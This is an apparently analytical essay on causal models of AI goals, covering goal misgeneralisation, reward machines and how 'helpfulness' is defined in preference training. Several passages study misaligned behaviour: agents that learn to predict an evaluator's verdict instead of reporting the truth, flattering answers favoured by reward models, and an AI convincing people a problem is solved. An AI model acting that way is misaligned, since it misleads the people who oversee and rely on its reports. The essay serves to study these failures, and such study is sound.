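*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) includes the scoring function in the graph as a variable. In its "mechanised causal graph", each ordinary variable V has a partner, Ṽ, which specifies how V depends on its causes. The scoring function is Ũ, the partner of the utility node U, so setting Ũ changes how scores are calculated, rather than overriding a score as setting U does.

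The main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse has a 0.75 probability of ending up on the side it chose and a 0.25 probability of ending up on the other. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The mouse's utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 otherwise, so going right has an expected utility of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left has 0.3. If the probability that the cheese is on the right is 0.1 instead, the expected utilities swap, and a mouse that knows this goes left. An arrow therefore runs from Ũ to D̃, the mouse's decision rule.

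Another arrow runs to D̃ from the mechanism for the mouse's position, because if the ice usually sent the mouse the wrong way, the mouse should choose the side without the cheese. To distinguish what the mouse wants from what merely helps it get there, Kenton and colleagues imagine cutting the link between position and cheese. The mouse would then stop adapting to the ice, which shows that its position matters only as a means of getting cheese. Their method uses this test to identify utility nodes from experiments. They define agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently.

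The mouse wants cheese throughout the example, so Ũ, which changes with the cheese's location, is not the mouse's goal. That location is part of Ũ only because the model has no separate variable for it. If we add one, Ũ becomes the rule "1 if the mouse and the cheese are in the same square", which stays the same throughout the example. Kenton and colleagues accept that the labels depend on which variables a modeller includes. If a model omits the utility but includes its direct causes, their method labels those causes as utilities.

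Which node counts as the utility also depends on the graph's level of detail. Their graph of an actor and a critic, the two parts of the kind of agent used in CoinRun, has two utilities. The actor's is the value that the critic assigns to its action, and the critic's is the accuracy of its reward prediction. Neither is the reward itself. A coarser graph of the same system has only one agent, so even a system whose code is fully known has no unique utility node.

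If Ũ contains only the scoring function, intervening on it would mean training the weather reporter again with a different scoring function. Like any reward function, Ũ stays fixed within one training project. Kenton and colleagues explain that an intervention on an ordinary variable affects one run, after learning has settled, whereas an intervention on a mechanism applies to every run, so the agent can adapt to it. Under their definition, the training process is an agent but the policy it produces generally isn't, because most reinforcement learning agents can adapt only through further training.

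A training goal can vary across projects, and it can have causes. Kenton and colleagues discuss a recommendation system whose score is the number of clicks that a model of the user predicts. If the developers fit that model to past data, a change in how people respond to recommendations will change the scoring function. Two features of a training set-up could then be confounded in the textbook sense of having a common cause. For example, a small budget might lead companies to use both crude scoring functions and narrow training data. But that confounding would exist across a population of companies, and it wouldn't explain why one system learned the wrong goal from its own training runs.

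*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that Kenton and colleagues' method finds an agent in one version of a model and none in another when the two differ only in whether they include mechanism variables. It calls this arbitrary and proposes a measure of goal-directedness that needs only an ordinary causal model. Kenton and colleagues could reply that the mechanism variables describe extra experiments, such as moving the cheese in every run. That seems a fair defence, but it also confirms that a mechanism node stands for something researchers do to a whole series of runs.

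### Goals that training cannot tell apart

Friedl and colleagues avoid the need for a goal variable by splitting the training environment into two parts. One is a causal model that contains only chance variables. The other is the utility function U, which they can compare with other functions. Let S be the set of conditions used in training, each of which is an intervention σ on the chance variables. They then define three terms:

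- **Goal-environment ambiguity:** training is ambiguous between U and U′ if the two functions have the same set of optimal policies under every σ in S.
- **Substantial divergence:** U′ substantially diverges from U if there is some σ under which every policy that maximises U′ does very badly according to U.
- **Goal misgeneralisation:** an agent misgeneralises if it is optimal for U under every σ in S, but under new conditions it is optimal for some other function U′ and does very badly according to U.

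The question about wind fits these definitions. U rewards an answer that matches the wind, and U′ rewards one that matches the report. As long as the gauge works, repeating the report is the only optimal policy for either function. When the gauge jams, an agent that maximises U′ always answers "calm". It then scores 0.3 under U, when it could have scored 0.7.

Their Lemma 1 states that if training is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent U′, and may produce any agent that is optimal for U in training, then it may produce one that misgeneralises. The proof is short:

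1. Take an agent that is optimal for U′ under all conditions, including new ones.
2. Under the training conditions, U and U′ have the same optimal policies, so this agent is also optimal for U there.
3. Training may therefore produce it.
4. Under the conditions where U′ diverges from U, the agent does very badly according to U.

The lemma depends almost entirely on the assumption that training may produce *any* optimal agent. Real training methods favour some solutions over others, as the experiments with gems and stars showed. Friedl and colleagues call a training strategy indifferent between two agents if, as far as the developers know, it may produce either one. The lemma therefore describes a failure that developers can't rule out, but doesn't give its probability. Developers who understood their learner's inductive biases well enough could avoid it.

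The definition of goal misgeneralisation is also too broad. Every policy is optimal for a constant utility function, so an agent that broke down in new conditions would count as pursuing "some other U′". Banning constant functions doesn't help much, because one can write a function that rewards correct answers in training and whatever the agent does elsewhere. The definition needs some limit on which functions count as goals. Langosco and colleagues supply one by giving different objectives different prior probabilities. But the definition is too strict about training, where it requires optimal behaviour. An agent that sometimes dies in CoinRun doesn't meet that requirement.

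### Correct code and code judged correct

Friedl and colleagues apply the definitions to an agent that labels code as correct or incorrect. Let Y be whether the code is correct, E a human engineer's verdict and D the agent's label. The agent receives a reward if D matches E. In training, the code is simple enough that the engineer is always right.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that training uses 1,000 pieces of code. After training, the agent sees 1,000 harder pieces, of which 300 are correct and 700 contain subtle bugs. The engineer would approve all 300 correct pieces but miss the bugs in 500 of the others. Compare an agent that can detect every bug and reports what it finds with an agent that predicts what the engineer will say:

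| Agent | Training: true labels | Training: labels the engineer agrees with | Harder code: true labels | Harder code: labels the engineer agrees with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports whether the code is correct | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Predicts the engineer's verdict | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 |

Nothing in the training data distinguishes the two agents. Theorem 5.2 generalises the example. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some under other conditions, and the training strategy doesn't favour any of the agents that are optimal in training over the others. Then training may produce an "evaluation simulator", which gives the answers that the evaluator would consider true.

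Imperfect feedback can be worse. According to Theorem 5.1, if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. If the engineer predictably missed bugs in 20 of the 1,000 training pieces, an honest agent would score 0.98 and a simulator 1. "Correct" and "judged correct" would still be highly correlated, but training would favour the simulator. Random mistakes do less harm, since an agent that can't predict them may still do best by telling the truth.

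Calling the simulator's behaviour goal misgeneralisation is complicated, because the definition measures failure against the training objective, which in this example rewarded agreement with the engineer. The simulator still maximises that objective on the harder code, and the honest agent does badly. The proof of Theorem 5.2 gets the intended result by taking U to be a function that rewards true answers and the alternative to be one that rewards agreement with the evaluator. This is reasonable, because the two functions have the same optimal policies in training, but it shifts the meaning of "goal" from the rule that produced the scores to what the developers intended. Their intention is not a node in the diagram, and the training scores don't determine it.

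### What "confounded" was meant to say

In the code example, the code's correctness causes the engineer to call it correct, so correctness and the verdict are associated without a confounder. The same is true of the wind and the working gauge. Goal misgeneralisation also occurred in CoinRun, where the two positions were confounded, and in the cheese maze, where they never varied. An explanation based on confounding therefore fits CoinRun but not the other examples.

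Goal-environment ambiguity covers all of them. To check for it, a researcher changes chance variables, such as the state of the gauge, the difficulty of the code or the position of the coin, and then works out the best policies for U and for U′ separately. This doesn't require making either function a variable or setting a goal to a value. I think most people mean this ambiguity when they say that a proxy was confounded with the intended goal.

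The definition also shows why some cases are harder to fix than CoinRun. In CoinRun, the developers could move the coin and still reward the agent correctly. To separate "correct" from "judged correct", they would need code that the engineer misjudges, but the reward comes from the engineer's verdict, so the reward would be wrong on that code. A better engineer would make fewer mistakes, but the reward would then depend on the new engineer's verdict, and the same ambiguity would arise wherever that verdict is wrong.

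### When developers and agents use different variables

Both U and U′ have to be functions of variables in the model, and someone has to choose those variables. Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent's model has the same variables as the true model of the environment. They list this assumption as a limitation, and ask what it would mean for an agent to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in its model.

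The assumption affects more than honesty. Suppose the code-labelling agent has learned to rely on some regularity in how programmers lay out their code, and the developers' model has no variable for layout. The developers can't write down the function U′ the agent is maximising, or describe a change that would separate it from U. They might check every alternative goal they can express, find no ambiguity and still get an agent that misgeneralises. Failing to find an ambiguity is therefore much weaker evidence than finding one.

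It might be possible to learn the agent's variables from its behaviour. Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all decision problems of a certain kind, a researcher can reconstruct a causal model of the environment from an agent's policies if the agent chooses optimally under a large enough set of domain shifts. If the agent is only nearly optimal, the reconstruction is approximate. The method relies on finding the point at which the agent's answer changes. Suppose an agent has to answer "windy" or "calm" without seeing a report, and w is the probability of wind on an ordinary day. The researcher tells the agent that the day will be ordinary with probability q and that otherwise the air will be forced to be calm. The probability of wind is now qw. If every correct answer earns 1, the agent should switch from "calm" to "windy" when qw passes 0.5. If it switches at q = 5/7, then w is 0.7.

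This calculation assumes that the researcher knows the utility function. If a correct "windy" earned 2 instead of 1, the agent would switch when qw passed 1/3, and the same switch at q = 5/7 would mean that w was about 0.47. More tests could rule out one of these two explanations. But *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that, without further assumptions, researchers can't infer both an agent's goal and its model of the world from behaviour alone, because many combinations of the two would fit. The theorem also assumes a fixed set of variables. Richens and Everitt note that an intervention can't add or remove variables, so their result can't show that an agent divides the world into the same variables as its developers do.

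### Goals about things that may not exist

The mismatch can involve more than a missing variable. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth argues that people's values are functions of latent variables in their own models of the world. People care about trees, cars and the happiness of others, all of which they infer from what they see and hear. They also care about the actual state of these things, not their own estimates, so someone who wants a stranger to be happy wants more than to believe that the stranger is happy.

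Wentworth's example of what can go wrong is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. In this person's model, ghost happiness might be a good variable. Neglecting a grave lowers it, a ceremony raises it, and the person can work out what would follow from do(ghosts = happy). But if there are no ghosts, no change in the world corresponds to this intervention. This is a different problem from a variable being hard to measure, or from one that can be set in several ways, such as total cholesterol.

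An AI that wants to help this person will make bad predictions if it uses the person's model, but if it uses a better model, the person's utility function has no input. Wentworth doesn't think every case is like this. The concept of a tree picks out a pattern that occurs in many places, and examining one tree helps predict what others will be like. Even an alien with a very different model could notice the pattern, so "tree" probably has a counterpart in any good model of the Earth.

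Many goals concern things that are less clearly real than trees but more real than ghosts. *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), a follow-up post, uses the example of depression. People often treat depression as a single hidden condition that produces symptoms, but many psychologists think it consists of symptoms that reinforce one another. Suppose people want to eliminate depression, and an AI's model contains all the symptoms and the links between them but no variable for depression. In the people's model, do(depression = 0) removes the one cause and the symptoms fade. In the AI's model, the nearest equivalent could be improving sleep, lifting mood or weakening the links between symptoms, and these could have different effects. The goal is therefore an ambiguous manipulation in the AI's model, although it was unambiguous in the people's model.

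Translating the goal into the AI's variables is the obvious remedy, and Wentworth favours something like it. According to the follow-up post, a good translation may not always exist, and an AI should not settle for convincing people that their depression has gone. The post instead proposes the standard that people should have reason to believe, according to their own model, that the AI's estimates track the true value of what they care about. They don't need to share the AI's variables, just as a patient can trust a psychiatrist's judgement of depression without understanding the psychiatrist's theory.

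This standard seems workable for sunshine, because the developers and the agent could agree on an instrument and compare its readings with the agent's answers. It is harder to apply to depression, because people would first have to decide which changes in symptoms count as improvement. It gives no guidance for ghosts, because the "true value" that the agent's estimates should track exists only in the person's model.

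## A maintenance robot: the goal as a condition on the whole run

The weather reporter gives a single answer, which developers can score at once. Other tasks take several steps, and whether an agent has completed them depends on what happened over the whole run. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) describe a maintenance robot that has to repair a faulty machine or else find an engineer and report the fault. They write its goal as a logical formula that is true of some runs and false of others. The formula is also the robot's instruction. Anyone can change the instruction, but it is much harder to say what it would mean to intervene on whether a run satisfies the formula.

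### Writing the goal as a formula

Richens and colleagues use linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to the ordinary "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬). The formula ○p, read "next p", is true if p holds at the next step. The formula ◇p, read "eventually p", is true if p holds now or at some later step. A statement without a time operator is about the current step, and evaluation begins at the first step of the run.

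In their example, the repair is a fixed series of actions, each of which must have the right result. Suppose there are only two. Let O mean that the robot opens a panel, F that it replaces a fuse and the machine starts, and E that it alerts an engineer. The goal is then

ψ = (O ∧ ○F) ∨ ◇E

The robot must open the panel now and replace the fuse at the next step, or alert an engineer at some point. Small changes to the formula give different goals. ψ′ = ◇(O ∧ ○F) ∨ ◇E lets the repair start later. A third version, ψ″, uses the operator "until" (U):

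ψ″ = (¬O U (O ∧ ○F)) ∨ ◇E

For the repair to count under ψ″, the robot must replace the fuse immediately after the first time it opens the panel. In these four runs, the panel falls shut whenever the robot drops the fuse, and the robot does nothing after the fourth step:

| Run | ψ | ψ′ | ψ″ |
|---|---|---|---|
| open, replace fuse, wait, wait | met | met | met |
| open, drop fuse, walk, alert | met | met | met |
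| walk, open, replace fuse, wait | not met | met | met |
| open, drop fuse, open, replace fuse | not met | met | not met |

The robot repairs the machine in the third run, but the run fails ψ because the robot took a step before opening the panel. The robot also repairs the machine in the fourth run, on its second attempt. Richens and colleagues use "until" for ordered sub-goals because they want an agent to move on to the next sub-goal once it has reached one, and they count a miss as a failure.

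The state of the world at one moment may not show whether the robot has met its goal. After two steps of the second run, the repair has failed, but the robot can still find an engineer, so it could still meet its goal. A running machine at the end doesn't show that the robot met its goal either, since someone else may have replaced the fuse.

### The goal as an instruction

Richens and colleagues treat an agent's policy as a function that takes the history so far and a goal as inputs and returns an action. Developers can send the robot any goal formula in any situation, so they can set this input independently of the history, and doing so is an ordinary intervention.

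Researchers can use such interventions to find out what an agent knows. Richens and Everitt's method, described earlier, changes the environment and keeps the objective fixed. The newer method changes the instruction instead. The easiest version to follow is in *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Suppose a researcher wants to know how often a worn socket accepts a fuse. The researcher lets the robot choose between two goals, exactly r successes in the next nine attempts or exactly r + 1. Each goal requires a different first action, so the robot's first action shows which one it has chosen. An optimal robot chooses the more probable goal. If it prefers r + 1 for every r from 0 to 6, and prefers r when r is 7, the chance of success on one attempt must be between 0.7 and 0.8.

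Richens and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. Take an agent whose probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable, for every goal with up to n sub-goals in sequence. From its policy, a researcher can estimate the probability P of any transition in the environment with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.5, n is 51 and δ is 0, the error is at most 0.1. Lu and colleagues object that real agents are not equally good at everything. They prove that if a non-optimal agent chooses actions using only the current state and the goal, no single failure rate below 1 holds for goals of every length. They therefore check an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. Both methods require researchers to be able to change the goal without changing anything else.

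One complication is that instructions with different wording can have the same content. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) separates the form of a goal from its meaning. For example, "eat out less" and "cook at home more" differ in form but are similar in meaning. In temporal logic, "eventually alert an engineer" and "not always fail to alert an engineer" are true of the same trajectories. But a neural network receives them as different inputs and may respond to them differently. "Giving the robot the goal of alerting an engineer" may therefore be an ambiguous intervention, whereas sending it a particular string is a definite one.

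### Confounding with an instruction

When the goal is an instruction, "confounded with the goal" can have its textbook meaning. Wang, Zhao and colleagues, in *DSAP*, a paper from the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, include the instructed goal in a causal graph. In their example, a robot arm learns to lift a cube and then has to lift an object of another shape. The shape, z, influences both the state s of the scene and the goal state g, and the goal influences the action a. The graph therefore contains a back-door path, which is a path between s and a that begins with an arrow into s:

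s ← z → g → a

Because the shape is a common cause of s and g, Wang and colleagues describe the two as confounded by z.

The maintenance robot can illustrate how this works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of its shifts are by day, with the lights on, and half by night, with the lights off. Its instruction is to alert an engineer on 90% of day shifts and 10% of night shifts, and otherwise to repair the machine. The robot always does as instructed. When the lights are on, it goes to find an engineer 90% of the time. If someone switches the lights on for every shift, it does so only 50% of the time. The lights have no effect on the robot, and the gap arises because the shift determines the lights and influences the instruction. Adjusting for the goal gives the right answer:

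P(alert | do(lights on)) = Σ P(alert | lights on, g) P(g) = 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.5

Wang and colleagues can't use this formula directly, because they can't observe z and don't know in advance which goals will come up in testing. Instead, they train a network to learn a graph of how the variables in the environment affect one another, and adjust for that graph. They report better generalisation than existing methods on tasks such as lifting, wiping and stacking. In their diagram, though, the goal affects the learned graph, so adjusting for the graph blocks the back-door path completely only if the graph contains all the relevant information about the goal.

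Because of this confounding, a robot whose instruction always matched the shift during training could have learned to go by the lights and ignore the instruction. Developers could expose the mistake by sending "alert an engineer" at night. But the lights can be confounded with the instruction only if the instruction varies between training runs. This explanation therefore doesn't cover a robot that gets the same instruction in every run, or the CoinRun agent, which received none. It also concerns only what the robot was told to do, and doesn't make the robot's success a variable that someone could set.

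### Adding a memory

Success is a success variable in the sense used earlier, because it is computed from the trajectory. Richens and colleagues measure performance by adding up the probabilities of all the trajectories that satisfy the formula:

P(τ ⊨ ψ | π, s₀) = Σ P(τ | π, s₀) · 1[τ ⊨ ψ]

Here τ ⊨ ψ means that trajectory τ satisfies ψ, π is the policy and s₀ is the initial state. The last factor is 1 if τ satisfies ψ and 0 otherwise. The robot can make ψ true by repairing the machine, which leaves it running, or by alerting an engineer, which leaves it broken for now. So in a study of whether the factory can resume work at once, "set ψ to true" is as ambiguous as "set total cholesterol to medium".

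A condition on the whole run also causes a practical problem, because most reinforcement learning algorithms assume a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. Many ordinary tasks violate this assumption. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) gives the examples of rewarding a robot for bringing coffee only if someone asked for it earlier, and for serving food only if it has washed its hands. The remedy is to add a memory of the relevant part of the past to the state.

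Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, propose a memory with a finite number of states, a rule for moving between them when certain events occur, and a rule for giving rewards. Their first example is fetching coffee and taking it to an office. "Key, then door" works in the same way. Suppose an agent has to visit a square with a key and then a square with a door, and the game's own state records only the agent's position. The reward machine is:

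| Memory | Event | New memory | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | reaches key | key visited | 0 |
| start | reaches door | start | 0 |
| key visited | reaches key | key visited | 0 |
| key visited | reaches door | done | 1 |

Nothing else changes the memory, and the task ends at "done". If the agent goes to the door, then the key, then the door again, the memory stays at "start", then changes to "key visited" and then to "done". The first visit to the door earns 0 and the second earns 1, so the reward is not Markov if the state is only the agent's position, but it is if the state also includes the memory.

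Let s be the position, u the memory and a the action. Toro Icarte and colleagues define the combined system as follows:

P(s′, u′ | s, u, a) = P(s′ | s, a) if the machine's rule takes u to u′, and 0 otherwise

The memory does not appear in P(s′ | s, a), so it has no direct effect on the environment. It affects the reward and, if the agent can see it, the agent's choice of action.

The condition on the run is now a state variable, with a value at every step. Designers can decide how much detail it keeps. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), an agent finds equipment, then gold or platinum, and then goes to a market. The machine has separate states for the two metals and gives a reward of 1 for gold and 1.1 for platinum. A machine for the maintenance robot could end in "repaired" or "engineer alerted" instead of a single "done". This would remove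 the main ambiguity in ψ, just as replacing total cholesterol with HDL and LDL removes the main ambiguity in total cholesterol.

### Setting the memory to "done"

Suppose a researcher sets the memory to "done" when the agent has been to neither the key nor the door. In a running program, the memory is a stored value that the program updates when it detects an event. The researcher can overwrite it whatever the agent has done, so it passes the test of independent fixability. But the agent still hasn't done the task. In the machine above, the edit ends the run without earning the reward, because the machine gives the reward only for the step that completes the task. If the designers had instead given a reward for being in the state "done", the edit would have earned it even though the agent hadn't done the task.

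Toro Icarte and colleagues change the memory to speed up training. After each real step, their method works out what the reward and the new memory would have been if the memory had started in each of its other states, except "done", which no reward can follow. Suppose the agent reaches the door before it has found the key. The real step earns 0, but with the memory set to "key visited", the same step would have earned 1. The agent can therefore learn the way to the door before it has ever completed the task. The method intervenes on the memory while holding the environment fixed, which is valid because the environment doesn't depend on the memory. If the door were locked to anyone without the key, holding the key would have to be part of the environment's state, and changing the memory alone would give the wrong prediction.

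Sensor errors can also make the record wrong without anyone editing it. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, consider an office of 108 squares, two of which have coffee. Their coffee sensor is right 99% of the time, whether or not coffee is present. In 10,800 visits spread evenly over the squares, it would fire about 198 times where there is coffee and 106 times where there is none, so when it fires, the chance that the agent has reached coffee is only about 65%. A machine that treated every signal as correct would often record steps that never happened. Parac and colleagues instead have the agent keep a probability for each memory state. They also assume that the agent always receives correct information about when a run has ended and whether it succeeded, perhaps because a person is supervising. Their method therefore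 relies on a judgement of success that is separate from the agent's record.

Theoretical work often defines the memory differently. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (2026) treats the state of such a machine as a deterministic function of the history of actions and observations. Under this definition, a researcher cannot set the memory to "done" while the history lacks a visit to the key. Since the past is fixed, the researcher would have to bring about the missing events, for example by carrying the agent to the key and then to the door. Every way of doing so is an intervention on the agent's path.

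### Tasks that no Markov reward captures

Designers need the memory because some tasks are impossible to express without it. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and chooses a reward function to make an agent, Bob, carry it out. They consider three kinds of task:

- a set of acceptable policies, which should all score higher than every other policy
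- an ordering of policies from better to worse, which may leave some pairs unranked
- an ordering of trajectories of a fixed length, which may also leave some pairs unranked

For each kind, they prove that there are tasks and environments for which no Markov reward function works. One such task is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's position. Always going north and always going east are both acceptable, but a reward based only on the current position and move is the same whether or not the agent has changed direction.

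A smaller example makes the proof very short. An agent passes through state s₀ and then s₁. It chooses action a₁ or a₂ in each, and the task is to use each action exactly once. Let R be the reward function and γ the discount, a factor that reduces later rewards. The two good runs score

R(s₀, a₁) + γR(s₁, a₂) and R(s₀, a₂) + γR(s₁, a₁)

The two bad runs score

R(s₀, a₁) + γR(s₁, a₁) and R(s₀, a₂) + γR(s₁, a₂)

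Both pairs contain the same four terms, so they have the same total. The good runs therefore can't both score higher than both bad runs, whatever R is.

Such tasks don't seem to be rare. Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, most with four states and three actions, and checked whether any Markov reward function captured them. In nearly every setting, some sets had no such function, and the share that did fell as the policies in a set became less alike. They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments without any one function working in all of them. (Abel and Ho restate the main result as if it held in every finite environment, which is too strong. In an environment with a single state, Alice can simply reward the acceptable actions.)

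### When memory removes the limit

In the two-action example, remembering the first action is enough. The designer can then give a reward of 1 in s₁ if the second action differs from the first, and 0 otherwise. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) reports that Abel, Barreto and colleagues solved the example with a simple method of constructing extra state (*Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent*, 2022).

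*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* also identifies what goes wrong without the memory. It states as an axiom that if two possible futures begin with the same step, that step may weaken the preference between what follows but must not reverse it. The preferences in the example violate this axiom, because a₂ is the better second action after a₁, and a₁ is the better one after a₂. The paper proves that a Markov reward function, with a discount that may vary from step to step, can represent preferences over histories if and only if they satisfy this axiom and the four standard axioms of expected utility theory.

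Memory doesn't help with every counterexample. Abel and colleagues also describe a task in which a policy is acceptable only if it would choose a₁ in a state that the agent never reaches. A policy that would choose a₂ there produces exactly the same runs, so no record of the run can distinguish the two policies, and the task can't be expressed as a condition on the agent's trajectory.

A finite memory also can't track every condition on a trajectory. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that a reward machine can't count without limit. For example, it couldn't check that an agent had visited the key exactly as often as the door when the number of visits is unlimited. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* adds that reward machines can't express conditions on infinite sequences, although temporal logic can. One such condition is "keep returning to the charger forever".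 No finite part of a run can establish it, so the memory could never correctly switch to "done".

Even when memory works, adding it changes the problem. Abel and colleagues restrict their study to Markov rewards because they take the environment and its states as given, and they note that rewards based on history may require a new set of states. A policy for the enlarged problem can choose different actions in the same position, depending on what is in memory. The designer has added a variable that was not in the original environment and defined it to track the task.

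### Two records of one run

A condition on a trajectory has a definite value at the end of a run. Researchers can define a node for it in the graph, estimate its probability and study what changes it. I think this is enough for measuring success, but not for a claim of confounding. Such a claim compares observing a variable with setting it, and defining a node for the condition doesn't determine what setting it would mean.

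Suppose the key lies on the only path to the door in every training level, and the agent reaches the door in 900 of 1,000 runs. One machine records "key, then door" and another records only "door". Both end at "done" in the same 900 runs. If the machines are stored records, the agent's path is a common cause of both. Someone could overwrite the first record after each run without changing the second:

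P(second = done | first = done) = 1

P(second = done | do(first = done)) = 0.9

The two records are therefore confounded in the textbook sense, as almost any two records of the same run would be. This confounding comes from how the run is recorded. Overwriting one of the records after a run doesn't show whether the agent would go out of its way for the key.

If "done" instead means that the agent really did these things, the two conditions overlap by definition, like reaching the coin and reaching the end in CoinRun. To separate them, the developers would have to change the level or the agent's path, for example by moving the key to a side room. An agent that went straight to the door would then satisfy "door" and fail "key, then door", without the developers having to edit either record.

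## A helpful assistant: a goal that people define differently

The maintenance robot's goal was a formula, so anyone with a record of the run could work out whether the robot had met it. There is no such formula for "be helpful", and developers train chatbots largely on the judgements of people who compare pairs of answers. A common complaint is that length or flattery was confounded with helpfulness in those judgements. That complaint makes sense only if helpfulness is a variable, and people disagree about what it includes.

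### What people mean by "helpful"

Suppose a user writes, "How long should I boil an egg for a runny yolk? I was going to give it twelve minutes." Here are three possible answers:

- Short: "Six minutes."
- Detailed: "Six minutes, then straight into cold water. Twelve would set the yolk. Give a very large egg an extra minute."
- Flattering: "Twelve minutes sounds perfect!"

Which is the most helpful depends on what a rater takes helpfulness to be:

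| Helpfulness means | Best answer |
|---|---|
| answering the question correctly | short or detailed |
| answering correctly in as few words as possible | short |
| answering correctly and adding relevant information | detailed |
| pleasing the user | flattering |

Researchers' definitions differ in similar ways. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, study reward models by having a language model rewrite answers. They point out that one could ask the language model simply to make an answer more helpful, or to do so by "providing additional relevant information or clarification". The longer instruction favours the detailed answer about the egg. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) emphasises how far an answer carries out the intention behind the prompt. Raters can apply the last definition in the table without noticing, though few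 people would defend it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes research that traces flattery to training that conflates helpfulness with "polite submission".

People also disagree about whether avoiding harm is part of being helpful. HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset of human preferences, treats the two as separate objectives, so refusing a dangerous request can count as harmless but unhelpful. Someone who thinks that helping people includes looking after their interests might call the same refusal helpful. More careful measurement would not settle the disagreement, because the two sides can agree on every fact about the refusal.

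### Changing only the helpfulness

Reber and colleagues define the effect of an attribute on a reward model as

effect = E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0))]

Here R is the reward, X is the prompt, and Y(1) and Y(0) are versions of an answer with and without the attribute. The two versions should otherwise be identical. If the attribute is helpfulness, they should have the same topic, sentiment and writing style.

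It is literally impossible to change an answer's helpfulness while holding everything else fixed. Two answers with exactly the same words, given to the same question from the same user, are equally helpful. Helpfulness therefore supervenes on the answer and its context, much as being below freezing supervenes on temperature. To change how helpful an answer to a given question is, someone has to change some of its words, and can hold fixed only the features that are not part of helpfulness. That requires a list of the features that are.

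The obvious correction to the flattering answer about the egg is to replace "twelve" with "six", but the answer then disagrees with the user, who had guessed twelve. No edit can correct the time and keep the agreement. If pleasing the user is part of helpfulness, the edit improves one part of the variable and damages another; if agreement is irrelevant to helpfulness, losing it is a side effect.

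An answer can also become more or less helpful when only the question changes. Reber and colleagues note that a recipe is helpful if the question is about cooking but not if it is about history. Replacing the question is a well-defined change, but it is hardly what developers mean by making an assistant more helpful.

### The debate over race as a cause

Social scientists face a similar problem when they ask how race affects outcomes such as wages. Dong describes the problem in general terms. Suppose a variable X consists of A, B and C on one plausible account, but only A and B on another. If C affects the outcome, an ideal intervention on X has different effects under the two accounts. No experiment can decide between them, because the dispute is about what X is. Total cholesterol doesn't raise this particular problem, because everyone agrees on its components.

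Race is Dong's main example. It is unclear which genes one would edit to change a person's race, because there is probably no set of gene variants that picks out a race, and genetic variation within races may exceed the average variation between them. If belonging to a racial group involves a certain cultural upbringing, an intervention on race has to change the upbringing too. If race is by definition a matter of descent, changing a girl's race also changes her ancestors' race. Otherwise, the intervention cuts the link between her race and theirs.

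Upbringing is the most awkward of these to put in a causal graph. A researcher might draw an arrow from race to upbringing, then hold upbringing fixed to find the direct effect of race on wages. If upbringing partly constitutes race, drawing that arrow is the same mistake as drawing the arrow from temperature to freezing, and holding upbringing fixed removes part of the variable under study.

Dong's complaint that Pearl is too relaxed about disputed variables applies especially to race, which Pearl seems to treat much like a biological attribute such as obesity. A defender of Pearl could reply that each precise definition of race gives a definite do-expression, which researchers can study separately. That seems right, but it replaces race with several variables, and "the effect of race" could refer to the effect of any of them.

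The philosopher Alexandre Marcellesi imagines a society with two racial groups that are alike in every other possible cause of wages, including education and experience. He argues that if one group still earns less, race must be the cause. Dong replies that real racial groups differ in many ways, which is why race is hard to define. The simplified variable may therefore no longer be the one people wanted to know about. Dong concludes that researchers should by default avoid using race as a cause, and that anyone who disagrees should explain what the variable is.

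Helpfulness is a good comparison for the question of whether something is part of a variable or an effect of it. In a graph with an arrow from helpfulness to length, length is an effect of helpfulness. But length is part of helpfulness if being helpful includes adding relevant information, which takes extra sentences, or if it includes being brief. Cutting the detailed answer about the egg down to "Six minutes" would lower its helpfulness on one definition, raise it on another and leave it unchanged on a third.

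In other ways helpfulness is easier to deal with than race. A developer can stipulate a definition for its own purposes, for example by telling raters that brevity counts as helpful, whereas no researcher can settle what race is by writing a rule. Users may still mean something else by "helpful", in which case the developer has defined the variable clearly but chosen the wrong goal. A developer can also easily make two versions of an answer and show both to the same rater, but nobody can produce the same person with a different race.

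### Rewriting an answer twice

To test whether a reward model favours an attribute such as helpfulness, RATE takes advantage of how easy it is to rewrite text. Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each answer to change one attribute and nothing else. Comparing the reward model's average scores for helpful and unhelpful answers would be simpler, but if the helpful answers in the data also tend to be longer, that comparison mixes the effect of helpfulness with the effect of length.

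GPT-4o changed other things anyway. In one test the attribute was whether a film review started with a vowel, which should make almost no difference to its score. The researchers had added typos to the reviews that started with a vowel. When GPT-4o rewrote one of these to start with a consonant, it also corrected the typos, and the score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. Comparing the two versions suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points.

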